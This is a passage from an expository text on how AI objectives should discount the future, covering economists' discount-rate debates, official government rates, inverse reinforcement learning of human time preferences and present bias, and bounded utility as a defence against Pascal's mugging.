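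Pitis acknowledges that time consistency, together with some mild axioms, lets the preferences of the first period decide everything afterwards, and he argues that a generation should not be stuck with its ancestors' preferences. One of his proposals lets each planner commit the agent for a limited number of steps. The first planner loses little, because it discounts the far future to nearly nothing. If the agent plays once and then works for 30 days, the first planner already scores more than the 3.00 it would get if the agent worked for ever, whatever happens later.

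His other proposal, historical discounting, fades out old preferences gradually. At each step, the agent mixes the weights it has accumulated with the objectives' current starting weights, and a number η between 0 and 1 sets the share of the accumulated weights. Pitis tests this on a version of the example in which the agent's preferences shift over the first ten days until it values play only as an occasional treat. At η = 1, the first planner's preferences never fade, so the agent plays once and never again, and the first planner scores 3.20. At η = 0.9, the agent plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, which is best by its later preferences. The first planner scores 3.105, a loss of 3 per cent. At η = 0, past preferences have no influence, and the first planner's score falls to 2.635.

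## Whose discount rate should an AI's objective use?

A designer who decides to discount must also choose a rate. Economists who advise governments have two main ways to do this. In the descriptive approach, they infer the rate from markets and people's behaviour, and in the prescriptive approach, they derive it from ethical judgements about how to treat different generations. In Ramsey's formula, r = δ + ηg, a descriptive economist starts from r, the return that savers actually earn, and a prescriptive economist starts from δ and η.

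### The case for market rates

The strongest argument for the descriptive approach is opportunity cost. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on a sea wall that will bring benefits worth $50 billion in 100 years. If it instead invested the money at 4.5 per cent a year after inflation, the fund would hold about $82 billion by then, and people would be better off with the fund than with the wall. A government that discounted at 1.4 per cent would still build the wall, because at that rate the benefits would only need to exceed about $4 billion.

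The argument works only if the government invests the money and nobody spends it for a century. Any government in between could spend the fund, which would leave people a century later with neither the fund nor the wall.

Market rates also leave out people who are not yet born, because they cannot trade today. The rates reflect bargains among living people, most of whom are saving for their own old age. A society that cared nothing for its descendants would save little, so capital would be scarce and its market rate would be high. A descriptive economist would then give the descendants' interests very little weight, without asking whether the living were right to neglect them.

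It is also unclear which market rate to use. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) reports that short-term government bills around the world returned an average of 0.8 per cent a year after inflation between 1900 and 2016, and longer-term government bonds 1.8 per cent. Since 2000 the figures have been −0.5 and 4.8 per cent. Bills mature too soon to serve as a guide to the next century, and the return on bonds includes compensation for the risk of inflation. Private businesses earn more, but part of that return compensates investors for risk.

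### The case for ethical rates

Prescriptive economists argue that a discount rate determines how much one group should give up for another, and that facts about investment returns alone cannot settle that question. Their critics reply that an economist who sets δ at zero substitutes his own values for those of the citizens whose money the government spends. Nordhaus, for example, objected that Stern's impartiality "stems from the British utilitarian tradition". Mogensen answers in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* that impartiality is also common outside that tradition.

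The charge of paternalism is strong when a policy affects only the people whose preferences it overrides. A government that forces an impatient worker to save for retirement overrules her judgement about her own life. But a government that prevents a flood in 2100 protects people who had no part in her choice, and her impatience is not evidence of what they want.

Voters may still object to unelected economists setting the rate. Drupp and colleagues report that many writers want a more democratic way of setting it, while others think the questions are so complex that specialists should play an active part. Nesje, Freeman and colleagues, who surveyed experts in philosophy as well as economics, argue for more inclusive and deliberative methods. But elections, like markets, leave out people who do not yet exist, since they can neither vote nor save.

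### Stern and Nordhaus

The best-known dispute about discounting followed Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change, which recommended large, early cuts in emissions. Stern used a δ of 0.1 per cent, an η of 1 and growth of 1.3 per cent, which give a rate of 1.4 per cent. Nordhaus used a δ of 1.5 per cent and an η of 2, and chose them together so that the formula would match the returns investors earn. With growth of 1.5 per cent his rate is 4.5 per cent, the long-term figure that Drupp and colleagues give for him. With growth of 2 per cent it is 5.5 per cent.

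At a discount rate of 1.4 per cent a year, it is worth spending up to $249 billion now to prevent $1 trillion of climate damage in 100 years. At 4.5 per cent the limit is $12 billion, and at 5.5 per cent it is less than $5 billion.

Pure time preference explains only part of this gap. The difference between the two values of δ changes the weight on a benefit 100 years away by a factor of about four. The growth term, which is 1.3 per cent for Stern and 3 per cent for Nordhaus, accounts for another factor of about five. An economist who accepted Stern's δ but Nordhaus's η and growth forecast would discount at 3.1 per cent, roughly midway between the two men's rates.

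### What experts recommend

To find out where economists disagree, Drupp and colleagues contacted 627 people in 2014 who had published articles on discounting in leading economics journals. They asked what these people would advise an international organisation that had to value public projects over more than 100 years. They analysed 197 responses, of which 185 contained numbers.

The median recommended rate was 2 per cent and the mean 2.3 per cent, although individual answers ran from 0 to 10 per cent. More than three-quarters of the experts found 2 per cent acceptable, and 92 per cent were comfortable with some rate between 1 and 3 per cent. When Weitzman asked more than 2,000 economists a similar question for a 2001 paper, their answers ranged from −3 to 27 per cent.

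The experts agreed less about δ. The most common answer was zero, and 38 per cent chose 0.1 per cent or less, but the median was 0.5 per cent, the mean 1.1 per cent and the highest 8 per cent. Two economists can therefore recommend the same 2 per cent discount rate for different reasons. One may set δ at zero and η at 1 and expect consumption to grow by 2 per cent a year, while the other may set δ at 2 per cent and expect no growth. Both would give the same weight to a dollar 100 years from now, but the first would count the welfare of a person living then in full and the second would count it at 14 per cent.

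Eighty per cent of respondents thought both ethical questions (the prescriptive approach) and forecasts of returns (the descriptive approach) were relevant, and the median expert put 70 per cent of the weight on ethics. Drupp and colleagues estimate that an expert who considered only returns would recommend a rate 2 percentage points higher than one who considered only ethics.

The experts also departed from Ramsey's formula. When Drupp and colleagues put each expert's own inputs into the formula, the median result was 3 per cent, but the median recommendation was 2 per cent. Experts who raised environmental scarcity in their comments recommended rates about one percentage point lower than the others, and those who raised uncertainty about 0.7 points lower. Scarcity matters because a richer society with fewer forests may value each remaining forest more, even if an extra dollar is worth less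 to it.

The survey covered a narrow group of academics who publish in leading journals, and Drupp and colleagues acknowledge that it may under-represent people from developing countries.

### The rates governments use

Britain's finance ministry, HM Treasury, sets a discount rate in its Green Book, the official guide to appraising public spending. HM Treasury's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* gives the current rate as 3.5 per cent, based on a δ of 0.5 per cent, an η of 1, growth of 2 per cent and an allowance of 1 per cent for catastrophic risk. The rate falls to 3 per cent for years 31 to 75 and to 2.5 per cent after that. Since 2018 HM Treasury has also limited calculations to 125 years, so British appraisals combine a discount rate with a finite horizon. A benefit in year 125 has a weight of 0.027, while the same benefit a year later has none.

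Before 2003 the Green Book used a discount rate based on opportunity cost. CETEx's *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book* recommends against returning to such a rate. HM Treasury published the independent review's conclusions on 30 June 2026, so the British rate may change.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the President's office, sets the discount rates that agencies use to assess regulations. Its 2003 guidance, Circular A-4, told them to use both 3 and 7 per cent. According to American Action Forum, a think tank, the lower rate represents society's time preference and the higher one the average pre-tax return on private capital. In November 2023 OMB adopted a single rate of 2 per cent in a revised circular. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the new circular applied to proposed regulations from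 March 2024 and that OMB rescinded it in February 2025, reinstating the 2003 version.

President Trump had ordered the reversal in Executive Order 14192. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* criticises the reversal because the 2 per cent rate was much more favourable to policies that protect future generations. Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, then restored the 1992 guidance on federal programmes, which has a standard rate of 7 per cent. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* also uses 7 per cent to compare the costs of regulations that start in different years. OMB updates a separate list of rates every year (OMB, 2026), but agencies use those for decisions such as whether to lease or buy, not for judging regulations.

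| Source of the rate | Rate per year | Value today of $1 million in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stern | 1.4 per cent | $249,000 |
| Median expert in 2014, and US regulations under the 2023 circular | 2 per cent | $138,000 |
| US regulations now, lower rate | 3 per cent | $52,000 |
| UK Green Book | 3.5 per cent, falling to 2.5 | $51,000 |
| Nordhaus | 4.5 per cent | $12,000 |
| US regulations now, higher rate | 7 per cent | $1,200 |

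### What the reward measures

All the rates in the table are for money, and each includes either the growth term or a market return. If an AI's reward counts dollars, a designer can reasonably use a rate of this kind. If the reward counts lives or welfare, the rate must not include the growth term.

Without its growth term, the British rate falls from 3.5 to 1.5 per cent, of which 1 point is an allowance for catastrophe and 0.5 is pure time preference. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* (2013), expanded in February 2026, now has separate tables of discount factors for health. An agent whose reward counts lives would, at the American rate of 7 per cent, treat one death now as equal to 868 deaths in 100 years. The figure would be 4.4 deaths at 1.5 per cent and 1.6 at 0.5 per cent.

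Opportunity cost does not justify a discount factor in the objective either, because it is a fact about what else the agent could do with its resources. Like extinction risk, it belongs in the agent's model of the world. Suppose an agent that doesn't discount is deciding whether to build the sea wall. If it can invest the $1 billion at 4.5 per cent for a century, it will invest, because the fund would grow to $82 billion and the wall's benefit is only $50 billion. If no institution could keep the fund intact for that long, it will build the wall. An agent with the 4.5 per cent built into its γ values the wall at $0.6 billion in both cases, so it would rather spend the $1 billion on something people can enjoy now.

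### Three places to get the rate

An AI could use its users' discount rates. This is the right choice when the consequences fall on the user, as when an assistant helps someone plan a pension, and it avoids paternalism. It is much harder to defend when the consequences fall on other people. Even if a system inferred each user's rate correctly, it would have no rates from people born in the next century, because none of them are users now.

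Users may also discount differently from each other, as in Pitis's example of a household robot that serves a couple. His method for combining their preferences fixes how the weight on each person changes over time, but it leaves the combined discount factor open. The designer could use the more patient person's factor, or whichever factor keeps the weights adding up to 1. Pitis calls this choice a normative question and warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work. He also considers whether there is an objectively correct time preference. Using one would remove the conflict, but the designer would have to replace the preferences people express with those they ought to have, which brings back the objection of paternalism.

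An official rate has the advantage that a government has justified it in public, and voters can remove that government. Such a rate suits an AI that ranks road schemes for a ministry. It suits a general-purpose system less well, because the British and American rates differ and the American ones can change with the administration. A model trained in 2024 to use the official American rate of 2 per cent would have been using an outdated rate by the following spring. Official rates also assume that each project is too small to affect the economy's growth, which might not hold for an AI that managed a large part of an economy.

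The remaining option is to set δ at zero and model growth and risk explicitly. If consumption grows by 1.3 per cent a year and η is 1, a dollar in 100 years has a weight of 0.27, while a person alive then counts in full. If the growth forecast drops to zero, the dollar's weight rises to 1 without any change to the ethical assumptions. Forecasts over such periods are poor, though, and an error of one percentage point in growth changes the weight at 100 years by a factor of about 2.7.

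Setting δ at zero is also a moral choice. In the survey by Drupp and colleagues, 62 per cent of the experts who gave a figure preferred a δ above 0.1 per cent. A zero δ also brings back the problem of excessive sacrifice, which a designer would have to limit in some other way. But a designer who wants a positive δ can add it to this kind of objective as a separate number and defend it. When an objective measures the welfare of people who can't take part in the decision, this is the most defensible of the three options, because the designer has to state any judgement about people separately from forecasts about money.

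### A proposal that sets the discount explicitly

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive an objective from axioms and leave its discount factors as open parameters. Their AI tries to increase human power, meaning people's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, without needing to know which goals people actually have. It measures a person's power in bits, so someone who can be sure of attaining any one of eight goals has three bits. It then combines everyone's power at each time step into one figure, giving priority to the least powerful, and combines these figures into a long-term score.

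The objective has two discount factors. The first, γ_h, lowers the value of goals that a person can reach only later. Heitzig and Potham justify it by noting that goals can become irrelevant over time, which is a version of the hazard reading. The second, γ_r, lowers the weight on human power at later steps. They justify it with an axiom called "Impatience", under which moving power from a later step to an earlier one always improves the outcome. This axiom is pure time preference applied to power, and it requires γ_r to be below 1. The sum would be finite even with γ_r = 1, because their model always ends after a finite number of steps.

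They list both factors among the objective's normative parameters and recommend no values, though their worked examples use 0.99. Suppose each step is a year, γ_r is 0.99, and the other parameters take simple values, so that losing one bit of combined power doubles the cost the robot assigns to a year. An action that permanently removed one bit starting now would lower the long-term score by one bit, while the same loss starting in 500 years would lower it by only about 0.009 bits. The robot favours higher-scoring actions to a degree the designer sets, but does not always choose the highest. If that setting made the robot avoid the immediate loss by odds of about 1,000 to 1, it would avoid the delayed loss by odds of only 1.07 to 1.

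Heitzig and Potham argue that their objective also discourages disempowering people in the far future, because delays do not affect the robot's choices. A delay that makes every goal take equally longer to reach has no effect, since it shifts all the scores by the same amount. But when a loss of power begins later, γ_r shrinks the difference between the scores, so their argument does not apply.

In another proposed variant, the robot first adds up each person's power over time, using a discount factor based on that person's life expectancy, and only then combines the totals across people. This ties the discount to the person's risk of dying. But the formula measures delay from the present, so the power of a person born in 100 years would be discounted for the century before her birth, when she had no risk of dying.

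## Can an AI learn human time preferences, and should it correct present bias?

An AI that used its users' own discount rates would have to infer them from behaviour, because few people could state their discount factor. Researchers call this kind of inference value learning. Its best-developed form is inverse reinforcement learning, which means finding a reward function that would explain someone's behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. Recommendations based on those preferences improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

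To infer rewards from behaviour, the method must assume how people plan, including how much weight they give to later rewards. If that assumption is wrong, the inferred rewards will usually be wrong too.

### One choice, three explanations

Suppose Maya comes home hungry every evening and can either eat a snack at once or order a dinner that takes an hour to arrive. She takes the snack on 73 evenings out of 100. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people choose noisily, picking the better option more often the larger its advantage. In the standard formula, the chance that she takes the snack is

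exp(S)/(exp(S) + exp(D))

where S and D are the values of the snack and the dinner to her when she chooses. A chance of 73 per cent means that S exceeds D by 1, so let S be 4 and D be 3.

A value of 3 for the dinner has at least three explanations. Maya may like the dinner less than the snack. She may value it at 10 but give a weight of only 0.3 to anything an hour away. Or she may value it at 10 and not discount, but expect the delivery to arrive only three times in ten.

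| Explanation | Takes the snack now | If dinner were ready at once | If delivery in an hour were guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste: dinner is worth 3 | 73 per cent | 73 per cent | 73 per cent |
| Impatience: dinner is worth 10, weight 0.3 | 73 per cent | 0.2 per cent | 73 per cent |
| Doubt: dinner is worth 10, chance 0.3 | 73 per cent | 0.2 per cent | 0.2 per cent |

All three explanations predict the same choices, so watching Maya for more evenings would not tell them apart. The only way to do that is to change the delay and the reliability separately, as in Tannira and Bettencourt's work on impatience. The best way for an assistant to help her depends on which explanation is right. If she prefers snacks, it should buy more of them. If she is impatient, it could order dinner an hour before she gets home, and if she doubts the delivery, it should find a better restaurant.

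### Discount factors in choice data

Economists call their version of the problem dynamic discrete choice. They infer preferences from sequences of decisions, such as when people leave school, have children or retire. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) shows that choices alone do not determine the discount factor, however many the economist observes.

Rawat and Rust describe a construction that makes every discount factor fit a person's choices equally well. It sets the reward for each option equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person picks it, which gives −0.31 for Maya's snack and −1.31 for the dinner. These rewards reproduce her choices exactly. Under the noisy-choice formula, they also make the value of facing any future choice exactly zero, so the discount factor multiplies zero and has no effect. But the rewards predict badly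 when the situation changes. If dinner were already on the table, they would predict that Maya still takes the snack on 73 evenings out of 100.

An economist can narrow the possibilities with a variable that affects an option's future consequences but not its immediate reward, as delivery time does for Maya. But Abbring and Daljord (2020) show that, contrary to common intuition, such a restriction does not generally single out one discount factor. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing people with different planning horizons can reveal both their rewards and their discount factors. Researchers usually fix the discount factor in advance, so the preferences they report depend partly on that assumption.

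### Watching someone who breaks her own plans

The problem gets harder if the person discounts hyperbolically and abandons her plans. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a woman who can buy a gym membership (a reward of −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30). Instead of buying or exercising, she can go home for a reward of 0. If she weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1+t), the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

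What she does depends on how she deals with this reversal. A resolute person keeps to her original plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that she would not exercise, so she doesn't buy it.

Suppose an AI watches her buy memberships and skip the gym, and somehow knows that she is naive and exactly how she discounts. It still can't tell whether she wants to exercise. The rewards above explain what she does, but so do rewards of 1 for buying the membership, −1 for exercising and 0 for the benefits, which would mean she enjoys being a member and slightly dislikes exercise. Both sets of rewards give buying an advantage of 1 over going home and later give exercising a disadvantage of 1, so they predict the same behavior, including how often she lapses. Without discounting, her best choice is to exercise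 under the first set, for a total of 13, but to buy the membership and go home under the second, for a total of 1.

Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity arises in nearly all tasks that are sure to end within a fixed number of steps. Suppose a person weights the next step, relative to the present one, differently from an exponential discounter with some factor γ. Then, whatever her true rewards are, some other rewards would produce exactly the same behaviour in her but have a different best policy under γ. An AI faces this problem whenever it tries to remove someone's present bias, because it has to combine her rewards with a way of discounting that is not hers.

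The theorem concerns what can be learned from one environment. In another environment, where the woman could buy the benefits of exercise without the effort, her choice would help to show which of the two readings is right. The theorem also treats all the reward functions that fit as equally good, but a learner with background knowledge could consider some much more likely than others.

### Programs that allow for temptation

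*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that uses such background knowledge. The program represents each possible person by her tastes, her beliefs about the world, how noisily she chooses, how steeply she discounts, and whether she is naive, sophisticated or consistent. It starts with uniform probabilities over a range of possible people, then raises the probability of those whose predicted behaviour matches what it observes.

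They tested it on simple maps with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice takes the shortest route to the cafe, passes a donut store and goes in. The program infers that she either chooses very noisily or is naive and values the cafe slightly more than the donuts. Beth reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids the donut store. The program can explain her detour as a sophisticated attempt to avoid temptation. If the noodle shop is closed, she may instead have been heading there without knowing it was closed.

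In a third test, the same person chose the donut store twice and the cafe once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the cafe, because she took the detour that avoids temptation on her one trip there. A program that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred that she preferred donuts and treated the cafe visit as noise. When Evans and colleagues showed the three trips to 50 people, 54 per cent thought she preferred the cafe.

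The researchers relied on human judges because they had no independent record of what the imaginary diner wanted. Their results show that people make similar inferences about temptation, but not that those inferences are correct, and both figures are only a little above one half. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority. When the researchers left open what the diner knew, participants explained her route by false beliefs or a plain preference more often than by temptation.

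Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods, including that of Evans and colleagues, treat a person's way of choosing as fixed, even though people are often still learning what they like. Someone who skips the gym in her first month may not yet know how she will feel after a year of exercise.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that allows how far ahead a person looks to vary with the situation. The system learns one reward function and several policies, each of which counts rewards explicitly over a different number of steps. It then learns which mixture of the policies best predicts a person's actions in each situation. In a road-crossing game with 52 participants, it predicted the exact action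 65 per cent of the time in episodes it had not seen, compared with 55 per cent for the standard method. In a driving game with 47 participants, the figures were 72 and 63 per cent. The inferred look-ahead also correlated with participants' self-reported anxiety and impulsivity.

As with the battery operators, someone who plans over a short window may still care about what comes later. Kim and colleagues fix γ at 0.99 for every participant, and each policy adds an estimate of the value beyond its window. In the driving game, the windows last between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds. A driver who plans three seconds ahead may care a great deal about getting home safely, so her look-ahead in traffic is a poor guide to her time preference. Better prediction is also weak evidence that the inferred rewards are right, since very different rewards can predict the same actions.

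### Separating values from errors

Evans and colleagues could infer temptation because they gave the program a model of it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, the process that turns rewards into actions, including all of the person's biases and mistakes. If the planner is unknown, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

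Scientists often deal with too many explanations by preferring the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces her behaviour regardless.
- She wants, at each moment, exactly what she does at that moment, and she considers nothing else.
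- She wants the opposite of whatever she does, and the planner always picks the worst action.

The second of these describes a person with a discount factor of zero. This very simple explanation can fit any life, even that of someone who saves for 40 years, by assuming that the person is completely impatient and that their tastes change to match every action. Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't help distinguish a sensible account of someone's values from its exact reverse, in which every reward and every tendency of the planner changes sign. The explanation that most people would accept is probably much more complex, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is in each situation.

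To rule out the absurd explanations, a designer has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are claims about what counts as a reasonable reward or a mistake. The designer can't infer these from observed behaviour. People seem to share many of them, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Asking a person what she wants doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is also behaviour, and to use it the designer has to assume that people usually report their wishes honestly and accurately. That assumption is reasonable in many cases, though, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions like it will be enough.

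The gym example depends on the assumption that the woman's plan to exercise expresses what she wants and that her later refusal is a mistake. Economists have argued for decades about whether that is true.

### Is the earlier plan the real preference?

The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin side with a person's earlier plan over her present-biased choice. In an example from their 1999 paper *Doing It Now or Later*, a person must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films get better each week, so the loss from missing one rises from 3 to 5, 8 and 13. With a present bias of β = 0.5, future losses count half. On the first Saturday, a naive person compares a loss of 3 now with half of 5 next week, and waits. She makes the same mistake on the next two Saturdays and misses the best film. A sophisticated person foresees this and writes the report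 on the second Saturday, at a loss of 5. Someone with no present bias would write it on the first.

O'Donoghue and Rabin judge these outcomes from an earlier time, when none of the costs is immediate. By that standard, the naive person bears a cost of 13 when 3 would have been enough. In later work they use the same standard to argue for taxing unhealthy goods and returning the revenue to consumers. The tax can help people with self-control problems consume less, and people without such problems may gain from the returned revenue.

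The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel are more cautious about overriding choices. In their 2004 theory of addiction, cues in the environment can put an addict into a "hot" state, in which he takes the drug whatever his preferences are, so an observer cannot infer what he values from that act. In a more general 2009 paper, they propose that economists respect people's choices, except those made when there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood the options. If the remaining choices conflict, the method leaves the options unranked. On this approach, the woman's change of mind at the gym is not enough to show that she made a mistake.

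An AI designer could have several reasons to favour the plan. People sometimes pay to restrict their own later choices, which suggests that they do not trust those choices. Evans and colleagues mention a smoker who smokes every day while wishing to quit, and an assistant that learned only from his purchases would keep offering him cigarettes. People planning from a distance also treat all the later moments of their lives alike, while people choosing in any one moment favour that moment. This last reason is strong, but it is a moral argument about fairness between the parts of a life, and it does not show that the person secretly prefers the plan.

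People can also misjudge choices they make far in advance. Someone who buys a gym membership in January may have forgotten how unpleasant exercise is, in which case they know more once they are at the gym. A person who plans never to eat dessert may later be right to have some.

In a 2016 paper, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue against the idea that people have hidden true preferences. They call the standard approach "preference purification" because it treats observed choices as a consistent set of preferences contaminated by errors. They argue that it models a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to expect such an agent to exist. Suppose someone chooses whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays at the front. She might still do so with unlimited knowledge, attention and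 self-control, since wanting something after seeing it is not an error of reasoning. If so, removing every error would leave preferences that still depend on the display.

Sugden suggests elsewhere that policy should give people the opportunity to get what they want at the time, even if their wants change. An assistant that followed this principle would help the woman buy the membership and later help her go home. The principle is harder to apply to people who want to restrict their own opportunities, such as a gambler who asks a casino to refuse him entry.

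An assistant can avoid part of the dispute by letting the user decide in advance. She could ask it to book a class and charge her a fee if she doesn't go. The assistant would then enforce her own decision without claiming to know her true self, and her request would be evidence that she did want to exercise. Naive people, who don't expect to break their plans, will rarely ask, although they lose the most. For them, an assistant could report what happened to their last five plans and offer the same arrangement. To go further without consent, the AI would need to know what the person values and which of her choices are mistakes, and the identification results show that her behaviour can establish little about either.

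Current systems do not adapt well to individuals. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* that reasoning models chose later rewards when prompted to think about the future, but adjusted only partly to a user's identity or location.

### Impatience about one's own life and other people's lives

Suppose an AI learned Maya's weight of 0.3 for an hour's delay and applied it to other people's lives. The weight would fall below one in a trillion within a day, so the AI would save one person this evening rather than a trillion tomorrow evening. When Maya takes a snack instead of waiting, both the gain and the loss are hers, so her choice doesn't show how much she would let strangers lose.

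Correcting her impatience would not supply that information either. A perfectly patient person who saves carefully for her own old age may care nothing about people born after her death, while a heavy smoker may care about them very much. An experimenter could vary the delay before Maya's dinner and watch how she responds, but could not do the same with a delay of 200 years, because nobody alive today will experience the results.

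Researchers can instead ask people directly. In 1994 Cropper, whose work on extinction came up earlier, published surveys of about 3,000 households with Sema Aydede and Paul Portney. A typical question said that, without new programmes, 100 people would die from pollution this year and 200 would die 50 years from now. The government could afford only one of two programmes that cost the same, one saving the 100 people now and the other saving the 200 people later. The researchers varied the delay and the number of later lives to find the point at which people switched from one programme to the other.

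For the median respondent, saving one person now was worth as much as saving 6 people in 25 years or 45 people in 100 years. The first figure implies a discount rate of about 7.4 per cent a year and the second about 3.9 per cent. At a constant 7.4 per cent, one life now would equal about 1,300 lives in 100 years. No constant γ fits both answers, which resemble hyperbolic discounting. Even the lower rate is much higher than the roughly 1 per cent a year implied by an annual γ of 0.99.

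These figures may overstate how many people give later lives less weight, because respondents could have had other reasons for choosing the programme that works now. Some thought that future technology would provide another way to save the later victims. Others might have doubted that a government programme would still be working after 50 years. Both reasons are judgements about probability and don't show that respondents value later lives less.

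In *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference* (2003), the decision researcher Shane Frederick tested how much people's answers depend on the way the question is asked. Questions like Cropper's again produced a strong preference for saving present lives, but other ways of asking produced little or none. When he asked people to compare one death from pollution next year with one death from pollution in 100 years, most called them equally bad. His question states both deaths as facts, so doubts about technology or government are less likely to affect the answers. But it may prompt people to give the answer that sounds fair, since their answer has no consequences for them.

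An AI that learned from the first kind of question would give a person living 100 years from now 1/45 of the weight of a person alive today. One that learned from the second would usually give both people the same weight. Choosing the question largely determines the discount rate, so the designer needs a reason for that choice that does not come from the survey.

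## Why would a designer bound an AI's utility, and what does it cost?

An undiscounted sum of welfare gives every generation full weight, but it has no maximum. An agent that maximises its expected value can therefore base its choices on outcomes it considers almost impossible. A bound prevents this, but also makes the agent refuse some gambles that most people would think well worth taking.

### Pascal's mugging

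Bostrom (2009) presents the problem as a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging* and credits the name to a 2007 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Pascal maximises expected utility, which he measures in happy days of life, and he thinks 2,000 such days are exactly twice as good as 1,000. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks for Pascal's wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back ten times as much tomorrow. Pascal refuses because he thinks there is perhaps one chance in 1,000 that the mugger will keep his word. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents, but Pascal doubts that he has so much money and finds this promise much less credible.

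The mugger now claims to have magic powers that can give Pascal any finite number of happy days. Pascal puts the chance that this is true, and that the mugger will keep any promise he makes, at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) days, so the expected gain is

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days

and Pascal hands over the wallet.

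A lower probability would not have saved Pascal. If he had chosen 10⁻³⁰, the mugger would only have needed to promise 10³² days. Pascal's mistake was to settle on the same probability for every promise, however large. He had resisted the offer of 20,000 livres because his confidence fell faster than the offer rose, and an agent whose confidence always fell that way would be safe. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues the story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for errors in his own estimates. That would protect him only if the allowance grew with the size of the promise.

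### Agents that consider every possibility

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that gives some probability to every environment a computer program could produce. Theorists use such agents, including AIXI, as idealised models of general intelligence. De Blanc proves that if a program can also calculate the agent's utility function, the expected utility of its actions converges to a definite number only if the function is bounded. If it is unbounded, the probabilities cannot fall fast enough to offset the growing utilities.

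The proof compares how fast the outputs of programs grow with how fast their probabilities shrink. Suppose the agent numbers all programs and gives program n a probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ. A slightly longer program can produce a far larger number, since a few extra symbols can turn 10¹⁰ into 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. The largest output among the first n programs therefore grows faster than any formula a computer can calculate, and repeatedly overtakes 2ⁿ. This means infinitely many environments have a probability multiplied by utility of at least 1, so the sum of these products does not converge.

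An agent with unbounded utility can't compare paying Pascal's mugger with refusing, which is a worse problem than losing its wallet. Refusing also has some tiny chance of leading to a vast reward, so neither choice has a definite expected utility.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to agents that act repeatedly and lists ways to avoid it. He calls bounding utility the simplest approach, but a designer could also exclude some environments, use a utility function that no program can calculate, or make utility depend on something other than the agent's perceptions. He admits that defining utility over perceptions is questionable, and compares it to assuming that people care only about their perception of their family and not about the family itself. An objective that measures the welfare of future people is not about the agent's perceptions,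 so his proof does not cover it, though he thinks the argument might extend to other kinds of utility.

### How a bound stops the mugger

Suppose Pascal expects 10,000 more happy days, and his utility for N days is 1 − exp(−N/10,000). His utility is now 0.632, and giving up his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him, would lower it by about 0.000037. The mugger can't raise it above 1, so even an unlimited promise, which Pascal thinks has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being kept, is worth at most 0.368 × 10⁻¹⁶. The wallet is worth about a trillion times as much, so Pascal keeps it.

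Under this formula, Pascal would pay for an unlimited promise only if he thought its chance was above about one in 10,000, which is 1 divided by the scale. With a scale of 10²⁰ days, he would still pay the mugger, even though his utility would be bounded. A designer therefore has to choose a fairly low bound to protect an agent from such offers. If an AI should refuse to sacrifice one life on a one-in-a-billion claim, its scale must be below a billion lives. With 8 billion people alive, its utility would already be above 0.9996.

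Bounding utility also doesn't guarantee that there is a best policy. In Lattimore and Hutter's stopping problem, the reward keeps rising but never reaches 1, so an agent that doesn't discount always does better by waiting one more step. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that AIXI has a best policy if its utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough ahead barely affect the total. A designer who replaces discounting with a bound may therefore still need to give late events less weight.

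### Do the axioms already imply a bound?

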